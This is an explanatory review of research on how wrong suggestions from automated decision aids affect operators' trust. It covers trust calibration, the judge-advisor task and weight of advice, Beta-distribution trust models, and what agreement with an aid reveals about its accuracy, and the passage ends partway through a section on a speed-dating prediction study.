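# How incongruent automation suggestions affect human trust in automated decision aids

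## What an incongruent suggestion is and how trust is measured

An automated decision aid suggests an answer, and a person, the operator, makes the final decision. Such aids help people screen baggage, diagnose patients and sort satellite images, and all of them are sometimes wrong. A suggestion is incongruent when it conflicts with the ground truth, the correct classification of the case. Since about 1990, researchers have studied how trust in automation grows and fails, and how incongruent suggestions affect it.

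### Three kinds of mismatch

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people to monitor satellite data for troop movements with a simulated aid. The aid marked each satellite's data red for troops or blue for no troops. Participants could let the label stand or open it for review to see a visual image, a thermal image, further data from the satellite and the aid's stated confidence. They could then click to agree or disagree.

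Suppose the aid labels an empty field "troops present". The suggestion is incongruent because it conflicts with the ground truth. If the analyst studies the visual image and concludes that the field is empty, there is also a disagreement, which means that the aid's suggestion differs from the analyst's own judgement. If the thermal image shows nothing warm on the ground, there is also a source conflict, which means that the suggestion differs from another source of information. That source could also be a colleague's opinion.

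All three coincide in this example, but they don't always. The analyst may mistake shadows for trucks and agree with the wrong label. Or troops might be hiding under netting, and an analyst who sees only grass would disagree with a correct label. The thermal sensor may also be faulty.

How often a disagreement points to an error by the aid depends on how accurate the aid and the analyst are. Rindfuss and colleagues set their aid to be right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. With only two labels, one party must be right whenever they differ. If an analyst would be right 80% of the time alone, and their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, the aid would be wrong in about 66% of disagreements at the lower accuracy and about 43% at the higher. An analyst who lost trust in the more accurate aid at every disagreement would therefore lose it more often over correct labels than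 incorrect ones.

The operator cannot see the ground truth directly and has to judge it from feedback, given after the decision, on whether the decision was correct, or from independent evidence such as the thermal image. Independent evidence is seldom conclusive. Rindfuss and colleagues told participants that the aid had access to satellite information they could not see, so when the image contradicted the label, the aid could have been either mistaken or better informed.

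For some decisions, nobody ever learns the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker whose decision aid correctly recommends the left-hand path as the shorter one. That path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The length of the paths can be checked, but there may be no knowable answer to which one the hiker should have taken. An experiment on wrong suggestions therefore needs a task with a settled answer, and its results are less certain to apply to decisions without one.

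### False alarms and misses

A detection aid can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, like the red label on the empty field. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, like a blue label when troops are on the move. Reliability, the proportion of the aid's suggestions that are correct, does not distinguish between them, so two equally reliable aids can be very different to work with. For example, if half of 100 images are empty, an aid with 67% reliability could produce 33 false alarms and no misses, or 33 misses and no false alarms.

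False alarms and misses also differ in how likely the operator is to find them. An analyst who is short of time and opens only the items labelled red will find every false alarm but no misses.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026; XAI is short for explainable AI) describes two kinds of operator error. A commission error is following an incorrect recommendation, such as sending a patrol to the empty field. An omission error is missing a critical event that the system did not flag, such as overlooking a column of trucks because no red panel appeared.

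### Trust, reliance and calibration

Many researchers take their definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that combined research on trust between people with research on trust in machines. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, what the operator does with the aid. Beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators who are very confident in their own skill may also work manually even when they trust the machine.

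Trusting automation too much or too little does damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit. The aim is therefore calibration, a match between trust and what the automation can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

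A trust score alone therefore cannot show whether trust is calibrated. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 studies and included only those that specified the system's real ability and compared trust with it. They excluded, for example, studies that only found higher trust among people who had received an explanation, because judging whether the increase was justified requires knowing the system's ability. Even in the included studies, they found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what the results could show. Benk and Sokol add that researchers usually test calibration by varying the aid's quality and recording how far people rely on it, so they use the same number to measure trust and reliance, which the definitions treat as separate.

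Trust can match an aid's reliability on average without helping a person tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose two analysts use the 67% aid and each accepts 67% of its labels. One accepts labels at random and is right only about 56% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 for right labels accepted, plus 0.33 × 0.33 for wrong ones rejected), which is worse than accepting everything. The other accepts all the right labels, rejects all the wrong ones and is always right. Both might still rate their trust at 67 out of 100.

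Two of Lee and See's terms come close to describing this difference. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of the automation's capability, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows that capability from moment to moment. Trusting right suggestions more than wrong ones is a demanding form of temporal specificity, because the operator has to tell individual suggestions apart.

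People can find it hard to judge when to follow an aid, even a very good one. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which participants judged pairs of faces with help from a simulated face recognition system. When the aid was more than 90.5% accurate, participants did better than they had alone, but consistently worse than the aid would have done alone. They tended to overturn its correct decisions and failed to correct its errors.

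### Questionnaires and repeated ratings

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and instead ask people about it or infer it from their behaviour. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures in use. The most common published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, in which people rate statements about the system, such as whether it is reliable or deceptive. Because the checklist is long, researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end of the task.

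A questionnaire given at the end relies on the operator's memory. It also gives one score for a whole run of right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show how any single suggestion affected trust. Kohn and colleagues report that the checklist has a positivity bias and is less sensitive than some other measures. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about what the person intends to do.

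Asking people to rate their trust more often solves part of this problem. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. The change in rated trust from one trial to the next, called the trust adjustment, is the most direct way to see how a single wrong suggestion affects trust.

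Rindfuss and colleagues paused the task every 45 seconds and asked participants to rate the statement "I trust this autonomous system" on a slider from "Not at all" to "Completely". This produced 2,304 ratings. Two new labels appeared every 30 seconds, so about three arrived between ratings, and a fall in trust cannot be attributed to any one label. The team also recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements, but they fitted their model to the slider ratings and used those as the standard for everything else.

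Repeated trust ratings interrupt the work, and they usually consist of a single question, which makes their consistency harder to check. If trust stays level after a wrong suggestion, the operator may have noticed the error and forgiven it, or may never have noticed it, and collecting ratings more often would not show which.

### Acceptance rates and the judge-advisor task

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that the operator follows, can be recorded without extra effort or interruption, but it measures trust only indirectly. Busy operators may follow an aid because they have no attention to spare, and people rely more on themselves when the risk is high, whatever they think of the aid. Kohn and colleagues therefore treat such behaviour as the result of both trust and other influences. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that trust ratings and behaviour generally rise together,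 though the strength of the link varies widely.

A plain acceptance rate includes cases in which the operator would have given the same answer without the aid. To exclude these cases, researchers use the judge-advisor task, which was originally developed to study how people take advice from one another. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, the participant makes a first judgement, sees the aid's advice, and then makes a final judgement. Researchers treat the difference between the two judgements as the effect of the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies the method to aircraft identification. Participants from the United States Military Academy and the general public had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail whether it was their own country's or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation and reconsidered.

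Researchers who know the correct answers can sort the cases in which a participant's judgement differed from the aid's advice by which of the two was right. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people guarding drones against intrusion, measures how often participants who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often participants who began with a right answer kept it against incorrect advice. Someone who always follows the aid scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) emphasises that appropriate reliance requires both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

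When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, discuss the weight of advice for pathologists who estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the aid suggests 40%, and the final estimate is 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, which means the pathologist moved halfway to the suggestion. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. A final estimate of 16% would give −0.2, a move away from the advice, and one of 44% would give 1.2, a move beyond it.

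The weight can indicate how precise a person thinks the aid is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if a person combines the two estimates according to how precise each seems, a weight of 0.5 means they treat the aid as exactly as precise as their own first estimate, and a weight of 0.75 means they treat it as three times as precise.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. With advice of 21%, a pathologist who moves from 20% to 23% scores 3. Many researchers cut values off at zero and one, which hides any movement away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between zero and one but ignores direction, so a pathologist who moves away from the advice, from 20% to 16%, scores 0.14, the same as one who moves slightly towards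 it. Their experts also made the first estimate two weeks before the aided one, so some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency.

More important here, the formula does not include the ground truth. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the true figure is 35% and harmful if it is 15%. The procedure also affects the result, because asking for a first judgement makes the operator look at the case and commit to an answer, so any disagreement is plain when the advice arrives. In the satellite task, the analyst sees the label first and may never form a separate judgement.

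### Three views of what a wrong suggestion does

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what happens to trust when an aid is wrong. In the first, operators track the aid's performance and trust it less when it fails. In the second, operators compare the suggestion with their own judgment and trust the aid less when the two differ, even if the aid is right. In the third, operators often follow a wrong suggestion or overlook the error, a tendency known as automation bias, so trust may not fall at all.

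## The view that wrong suggestions lower trust

On the first view, trust depends on the aid's record, not on the operator's own opinion of the case. Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust in automation: its purpose (what its designers built it for), its process (how it works) and its performance (what it has achieved so far). A wrong suggestion is direct evidence about performance, so an operator who learns of one has good reason to trust the aid less.

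### Pump faults and wrong diagnoses

The classic evidence comes from Lee and Moray's (1992) simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants ran two pumps and a heater, each either automatically or by hand. The automation worked properly until trial 26, when a pump failed to respond accurately, and the fault returned on trial 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose gently while the pump was reliable and dropped steeply after both faults. Lee and See add that operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently of the faulty one, though they might have if the faults had merely annoyed them.

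Lee and Moray summarised the changes in an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (output divided by input), F indicates whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial. Because F is a separate term, a fault can lower trust by more than the lost output would explain.

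Because of the carry-over, a fault also lowers trust on later trials. If φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 2 points on one trial, trust would be 1.2 points lower on the next trial and 0.72 points lower on the one after. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation on the same kind of plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of faults lasted for several trials.

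Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied an aid that, unlike a pump, gave operators an answer to accept or reject. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid named the fault and offered to carry out the repair. Before confirming, the students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and graphs. If they sent the wrong repair order, a warning light stayed red.

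Two of the groups worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks and rated their trust from 1 to 10 before each block and at the end. One group received 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Their trust rose over the first three blocks, and the error brought it down to slightly below where it had started. The other group received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning and another at the end. Their trust fell sharply after the first error and had not fully recovered after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that error. The second error lowered trust again, but by less.

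Students who had encountered the early error also looked up more of the readings they needed to verify the later correct diagnoses (97.4%, compared with 92.0% among those who had not). Across the whole experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had already encountered an error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

These results fit equally well with the view that errors lower trust and the rival view that disagreement does. Of the 88 students, 77 recognised that the final diagnosis was wrong. For them, the aid's diagnosis was both wrong and contrary to their own judgement, and either could have lowered their trust. An experiment that separates the two needs cases in which the aid and the operator make the same mistake.

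### Forty trials of picture recognition

Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, found that an invalid recommendation lowers trust by more than a valid one raises it. They also found that the size of the change depends on how well people can do the task themselves and on the task's outcome. In an experiment published in 2021, Yang and colleagues explored both points in more detail. Its design also happens to produce the shared mistakes that the earlier studies lacked.

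Seventy-five participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of the next 40 trials, they saw one old picture and one new one and chose the one they remembered. They rated their confidence, saw a message that an image recognition algorithm suggested the left or the right picture, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the team converted to 0–100.

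Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, so it made 12, 8 or 4 errors in 40 trials. The experimenters told participants that the aid was imperfect but not how imperfect.

The first choice, the suggestion and the final choice could each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. The table gives the average trust adjustment for each, in points out of 100, and the number of participants who showed the pattern.

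| First choice | Suggestion | Final choice | Aid and operator | Participants | Trust adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Agree | 68 | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Agree | 1 | Too rare to analyse |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Disagree | 63 | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Disagree | 63 | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Disagree | 72 | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Disagree | 71 | +1.9 |
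| Right | Right | Wrong | Agree | 5 | Too rare to analyse |
| Right | Right | Right | Agree | 73 | +1.2 |

Trust fell after wrong suggestions and rose after right ones in all six patterns that the team could analyse, and each average change differed reliably from zero. The falls were larger than the rises. When the operator was wrong throughout a trial, trust fell by 4.2 points after a wrong suggestion and rose by 1.6 after a right one. When the operator was right throughout, it fell by 3.7 and rose by 1.2. One wrong suggestion therefore offset roughly three right ones, even for people who often encountered errors.

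People reacted very differently. The standard deviations for wrong suggestions were between 4.2 and 4.6 points, about as large as the averages, so an average loss of four points describes few individuals well.

The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of the adjustments, but it did affect trust after the last trial, which averaged 56.6 in the 70% group, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the accumulated effect of errors, since a less reliable aid makes more of them and each one lowers trust.

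### Error apart from disagreement

Operators had only two pictures to choose from, so a wrong suggestion always differed from a correct choice and matched an incorrect one. The patterns therefore show how an error affects trust with and without a disagreement.

When the aid agreed with the operator and both were wrong, trust fell by 4.2 points. When the aid disagreed with the operator and was right, trust rose by 1.6 points if the operator stuck to the wrong picture and by 1.9 if the operator switched. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement lowered trust. Trust also rose more after right suggestions that contradicted the operator than after those that confirmed a correct choice.

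Disagreement may still affect how much an error lowers trust. Among trials that ended in a wrong final choice, a wrong suggestion lowered trust by 5.0 points if the operator's first answer was right and by 4.2 if it was wrong. That gap is small, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.07). When operators disagreed with a wrong suggestion and kept their own answer, their trust fell by 3.7 points, less than among those who had agreed with it.

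A cleaner comparison would hold the final result constant across cases, but participants almost never abandoned an answer that the aid confirmed. Only one person did so when the shared answer was wrong, and five did when it was right. A shared mistake therefore nearly always led to a wrong final choice, while a disagreement could lead to a right or wrong one.

The experiment shows that an aid's error lowers trust once the operator knows about it, so the result depends on feedback. Participants learned only whether their final choice was right, but because there were just two pictures, they could work out whether the aid had been right too. They rated their trust after this feedback. If they had rated it before, those who made the same mistake as the aid would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

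### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

The errors in the table lowered trust by different amounts. If operators simply kept a record of the aid's successes and failures, every error would lower trust equally, so Yang and colleagues conclude that operators are rational only to a certain extent. They attribute the differences to two known habits of judgement.

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, whom a clinical system wrongly places at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark, a well-insured hypochondriac, insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and the doctors find and remove cancerous polyps. Brian cannot afford the examination and is soon diagnosed with cancer. The system made the same mistake with both men, but Brian will probably think much less of the system than Mark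 will.

The matching cases in the experiment involve operators who began with the right picture and received a wrong suggestion. Trust fell by 5.0 points among those who accepted the suggestion and ended up wrong, and by 3.7 among those who rejected it. Yang and colleagues describe the smaller loss as partial forgiveness of an error that did no harm. They found no such effect for right suggestions, where trust rose by 1.9 and 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

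The milder loss may have another cause. Operators chose whether to follow the wrong suggestion, rather than being assigned to. An operator who trusts the aid more at a given moment is more likely to give in to it, and also has more trust to lose when it proves wrong. Some of the 1.3-point difference may therefore come from operators' trust before the error rather than from the outcome.

The contrast effect is a shift in judgement caused by something the person has just seen or sees alongside. Interviewers, for instance, rate a job candidate partly by comparison with the previous two. Here the operator compares the aid's suggestion with their own answer. Among trials that ended well, a right suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points when the operator had at first been wrong and by 1.2 when the operator had been right. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid failed on a picture the operator had recognised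 and by 4.2 when it failed on one the operator had not, a weaker difference in the same direction.

This may not be a bias. Suppose a good aid recognises 99% of easy pictures and 90% of hard ones, while a poor aid recognises 95% and 60%. A success on an easy picture is very weak evidence that the aid is good, because it is only 1.04 times as likely with the good aid as with the poor one (0.99 / 0.95). A success on a hard picture is 1.5 times as likely with the good aid (0.90 / 0.60). A failure is five times as likely with the poor aid on an easy picture, and four times as likely on a hard one. An operator who takes their own mistake as a sign that the picture was hard should therefore give the aid more credit for getting it right, and should blame it more for failing where they succeeded. The participants did both. They knew only that the aid was imperfect, so they had no reason to rule out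 that it also did worse on hard pictures.

### Trust as a Beta distribution

Failures lower trust more than successes raise it. This also looks like a bias, and researchers often describe it as one. Whether it is one depends on how an unbiased operator would behave, which can be worked out using the model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020).

They represent an operator's trust as a Beta distribution. This is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. One can think of α as the operator's stock of good experience with the aid and β as the stock of bad experience. The starting values stand for whatever attitude the operator brings to the task. The model's prediction for rated trust is the mean of the distribution:

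trust = α / (α + β)

After each success α grows by a fixed amount, wˢ, and after each failure β grows by another fixed amount, wᶠ.

An operator with α = 8 and β = 2 has a mean trust of 8/10, or 0.80. If each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, a right suggestion raises trust to 9/11, or 0.82, and a wrong one lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. The wrong suggestion changes trust four times as much as the right one (0.073 versus 0.018), although both carry the same weight.

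The general formulas show where the ratio comes from. Writing D for α + β:

gain from a success = wˢβ / [D(D + wˢ)]

loss from a failure = wᶠα / [D(D + wᶠ)]

With equal weights, the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success is α/β, here 8/2 = 4. An operator whose trust is 0.80 already expects the aid to be right, so a failure surprises them more than a success. At a trust of 0.50, the two would change trust equally. At 0.20, with α = 2 and β = 8, a success would raise trust by 0.073 and a failure would lower it by 0.018.

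The larger loss of trust after errors also keeps trust accurate. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the operator's trust will on average rise by 0.8 × 0.018 and fall by 0.2 × 0.073 per trial, and these amounts are almost equal. If successes and errors changed trust by the same amount, trust in this aid would drift above the level it deserves. The larger loss after errors therefore does not prove that operators are biased against the aid.

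*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration (2018)* provides some independent support for this reading, using a different kind of model based on people watching a robot clear a table. There too, failures lowered trust more when it was high, and successes raised it more when it was low.

In the picture-recognition experiment, the losses in trust were 2.6 and 3.1 times the gains. As a rough comparison, the equal-weight model produces those ratios when trust is about 0.72 and 0.76, and average trust across the three groups was about 0.71 at the end of the experiment. On these figures, the model can explain the asymmetry without a bias. The model fits less well with the finding that reliability had no detectable effect on the adjustments, because operators of the 90% aid ended with much higher trust than operators of the 70% aid and should therefore have shown a higher ratio of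 losses to gains. However, Yang and colleagues' sample was only large enough to reliably detect large effects.

### Whether failures carry extra weight

In the model, a true bias against failures would mean that the failure weight, wᶠ, is larger than the success weight, wˢ. Guo and Yang estimated both weights from the ratings of 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector, right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, warned them of danger, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the failure weight was larger than the success weight. This suggests that errors lowered these participants' trust more than an equal weighting of successes and failures would justify.

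The life-support experiment also supports this. If successes and failures had equal weight, an operator whose trust stood at 0.80 would need four successes to recover from one failure, and an operator at 0.90 would need nine. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment needed about 20. This figure comes from group averages on a ten-point scale, so the exact number means little, but it is well above what we would expect with equal weights.

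Unequal weights also have a lasting effect. If an aid is right with probability r, the model's trust eventually settles at:

r wˢ / [r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ]

When the weights are equal, this reduces to r, so trust eventually matches reliability. Guo and Yang illustrate the unequal case with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. At those values, trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time would settle at only 0.62.

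Confidence in the estimated weights depends on how well the model fits. Guo and Yang predicted each participant's trust from the other 38 people's data, the participant's own ratings in the first ten trials and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for another existing model on the same data. Guo and Yang attribute part of the improvement to how their model treats experience. An operator with α = 80 and β = 20 has the same trust, 0.8, as one with α = 8 and β = 2, but a failure of weight 1 lowers the first operator's trust to 0.79 and the second's to 0.73, because a single failure matters less after more experience. Lee and Moray's equation does not account for this. However, Guo and Yang did not test their model against a version with equal weights, so the fit does not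 show how much the extra weight on failures contributes.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, applied the same model to advice with a less obvious right answer. Forty-five people searched 100 houses for threats while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which was safe but slow. The researchers counted the advice as a success if following it would have led to a better combined result for time and the soldier's health than doing the opposite. Trust often rose after successes and fell after failures, and the model's typical prediction error was 0.127. In this study and Guo and Yang's, the model described most people fairly well but not those whose trust swung widely.

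All these calculations depend on knowing whether each suggestion was right, and Guo and Yang's model assumes that the operator finds out immediately. When this isn't known, researchers have to choose another standard. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) wanted to update their trust estimates continuously while a robot arm moved tiles, before anyone could say whether it had succeeded. They had a human co-worker guide the arm through the task, treated those demonstrations as the best way to do it, and scored the robot by how closely it matched them. A robot that found a better route than the co-worker's would therefore score lower than one that copied the co-worker.

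## The view that disagreement with the operator lowers trust

Operators can count an aid's errors only if they find out about them, and often they don't. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a model that helps to decide college admissions. If the college rejects an applicant, nobody can observe how that applicant would have done. An operator with no feedback, and no colleague or second instrument to consult, can compare the aid only with their own judgement. On the second view, that comparison determines how much they trust the aid.

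Disagreement may lower trust partly because of vanity. People tend to treat their own view as objective and to regard those who disagree as uninformed or biased, which psychologists call naive realism. But the best argument for this view doesn't depend on vanity, because anyone who is right more often than wrong can learn something about an aid from how often it agrees with them.

### What agreement reveals about an aid

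Take a task with two possible answers, and let a be the proportion of cases the operator would get right alone and b the proportion the aid gets right. If their errors are independent, so that the aid does no worse on the cases the operator gets wrong, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The formula comes from *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020). Suppose the operator is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so they agree in 62% and disagree in 38%. The aid is right and the operator wrong in 24% of cases, which is 63% of the disagreements.

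A disagreement still makes it more likely that the aid is wrong. The chance of this is 20% before the operator compares answers, 37% if the two disagree (14/38), and about 10% if they agree (6/62). Operators therefore have reason to trust a suggestion less when it contradicts them. But they would be mistaken to conclude that the aid is probably wrong, because in this example the operator is more likely to have erred.

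One disagreement is also weak evidence about the aid's overall reliability. This operator would disagree in 46% of cases with an aid that is right 60% of the time, and in 38% of cases with an aid that is right 80% of the time, so a disagreement is only 1.2 times as likely with the worse aid. An error is twice as likely with the worse aid (40% against 20%). A disagreement should therefore lower trust in an aid much less than an error that the operator learns about from feedback.

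How much operators can learn from agreement depends on how good they are at the task. The table shows how often operators of different accuracy would agree with three aids.

| Operator's accuracy | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

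An operator who performs at chance agrees with any aid half the time, so agreement can't help them tell a good aid from a bad one. Each extra percentage point of reliability in the aid changes agreement by 2a − 1 points, where a is the operator's accuracy. For the operator who is right 70% of the time, this is an increase of 0.4 points. If a case is deceptive enough that operators are usually wrong about it, 2a − 1 is negative and they agree more often with the worse aid.

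The table also shows that operators who take the agreement rate as the aid's reliability will underrate any aid that is better than chance, unless they are always right themselves. For example, an operator who is right 70% of the time will judge an aid that is right 80% of the time to be right only 62% of the time.

Operators can judge an aid better by taking their own confidence into account. Suppose the same operator finds half the cases easy and gets 90% of them right, but guesses on the other half. On the easy cases, the 80% aid agrees with the operator 74% of the time and the 60% aid 58%. On the guesses, both aids agree with the operator 50% of the time. Only the easy cases help distinguish the aids, so an operator who takes disagreements seriously when sure and ignores them when guessing will tell the two apart sooner.

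Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people judge advisers by an agreement-in-confidence heuristic. When an adviser agrees with them, people credit it with a chance of being right equal to their own confidence, and when it disagrees, they credit it with one minus that confidence. Someone who is 95% sure credits a dissenting adviser with 0.05, while someone who is 55% sure credits it with 0.45. The rule ignores anything the person already knows about the adviser. An operator who is 70% sure would credit a dissenting aid with 0.30, even if the aid is known to be right 80% of the time and so has a 63% chance of being right in that disagreement.

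### Learning about advisers without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn in this way. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and decided which box held more. The difficulty adjusted to keep each person's accuracy at about 71%. After answering and rating their confidence, participants heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph of a face, and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual trials.

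Participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and were influenced more by their advice. Feedback did not reliably change either result. In the group without feedback, the accurate advisers clearly had more influence, but the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Each group had only 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. Still, it shows that people can learn something about an adviser's accuracy without being told who was right.

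### When the aid shares the operator's mistakes

In that experiment, the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' errors. Outside the laboratory, an operator and an aid will tend to be wrong on the same cases if they work from the same blurred image, or if the aid learned from examples labelled by people who share the operator's habits of judgement.

Shared errors can greatly change the agreement rate. In the earlier example, the operator is right 70% of the time and the aid is right 80% of the time. If every one of the aid's errors falls on a case the operator also gets wrong, the two agree in 90% of cases. If none does, they agree in 50%. The aid is equally reliable either way, but an operator who judges it by agreement would rate it much higher in the first situation.

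Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with another 46 people, varied advisers' agreement and accuracy separately. Participants were right on about seven trials in ten, so the experimenters could set both rates by fixing how often each adviser agreed with right answers and with wrong ones. One adviser agreed, on average, with 5.5 of every seven right answers and 2.5 of every three wrong ones, so it agreed with the participant 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time. Another agreed with 5.5 of every seven right answers but only 0.5 of every three wrong ones, so it agreed 60% of the time and was right 80% of the time. Of the other two advisers, one had a rate of 80% for both agreement and accuracy, and the other had 60% for both.

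Without feedback, participants gave higher ratings to advisers that agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no apparent effect. They rated the adviser that repeated their mistakes above the one that could have corrected them. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, but agreement still had some effect. Advisers that often disagreed also had less influence even when they agreed, so participants had formed a lasting opinion of each adviser and were not just discounting advice that contradicted them.

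A small result from the group without feedback supports the idea that confidence matters. These participants' ratings did not depend on the advisers' accuracy, but their answers moved slightly more towards the accurate advisers (p = 0.05). Agreement-in-confidence would produce this difference because people tend to be surer when they are right, whereas a plain count of agreements would not, because it treats them all alike.

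The third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly, with 48 people in the analysis. Three advisers had the same accuracy (70%) and overall rate of agreement (58%), but agreed on different trials. When participants had the right answer, one adviser agreed more often if they were confident, one agreed more often if they were unsure, and one agreed equally often in both cases. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser that agreed more often when they were confident. Its ratings were reliably higher than those of the adviser whose agreement didn't depend on confidence, but not reliably higher than those of the adviser that agreed more often when they were unsure.

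When participants received feedback, their preference reversed, and they favored the adviser that agreed with them when they were unsure. This adviser is more useful because it gives support when people need it. People who judge advisers by whether they agree when people are already confident therefore risk preferring the one that adds least to what they know.

The preference can also reinforce itself. In Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations, agents without feedback came to trust other agents that shared their bias. When the agents also chose whom to consult based on trust, their biases persisted and could grow.

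### Agreement with a machine learning model

The advisers in the dot experiments had human faces and voices, and people may judge a machine differently. Lu and Yin tested the same idea with a machine learning model, a program that learns to make predictions from past examples. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The task was to predict whether a participant in a real speed-dating event had wanted to see their date again. Each person read a profile, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and made a final prediction.

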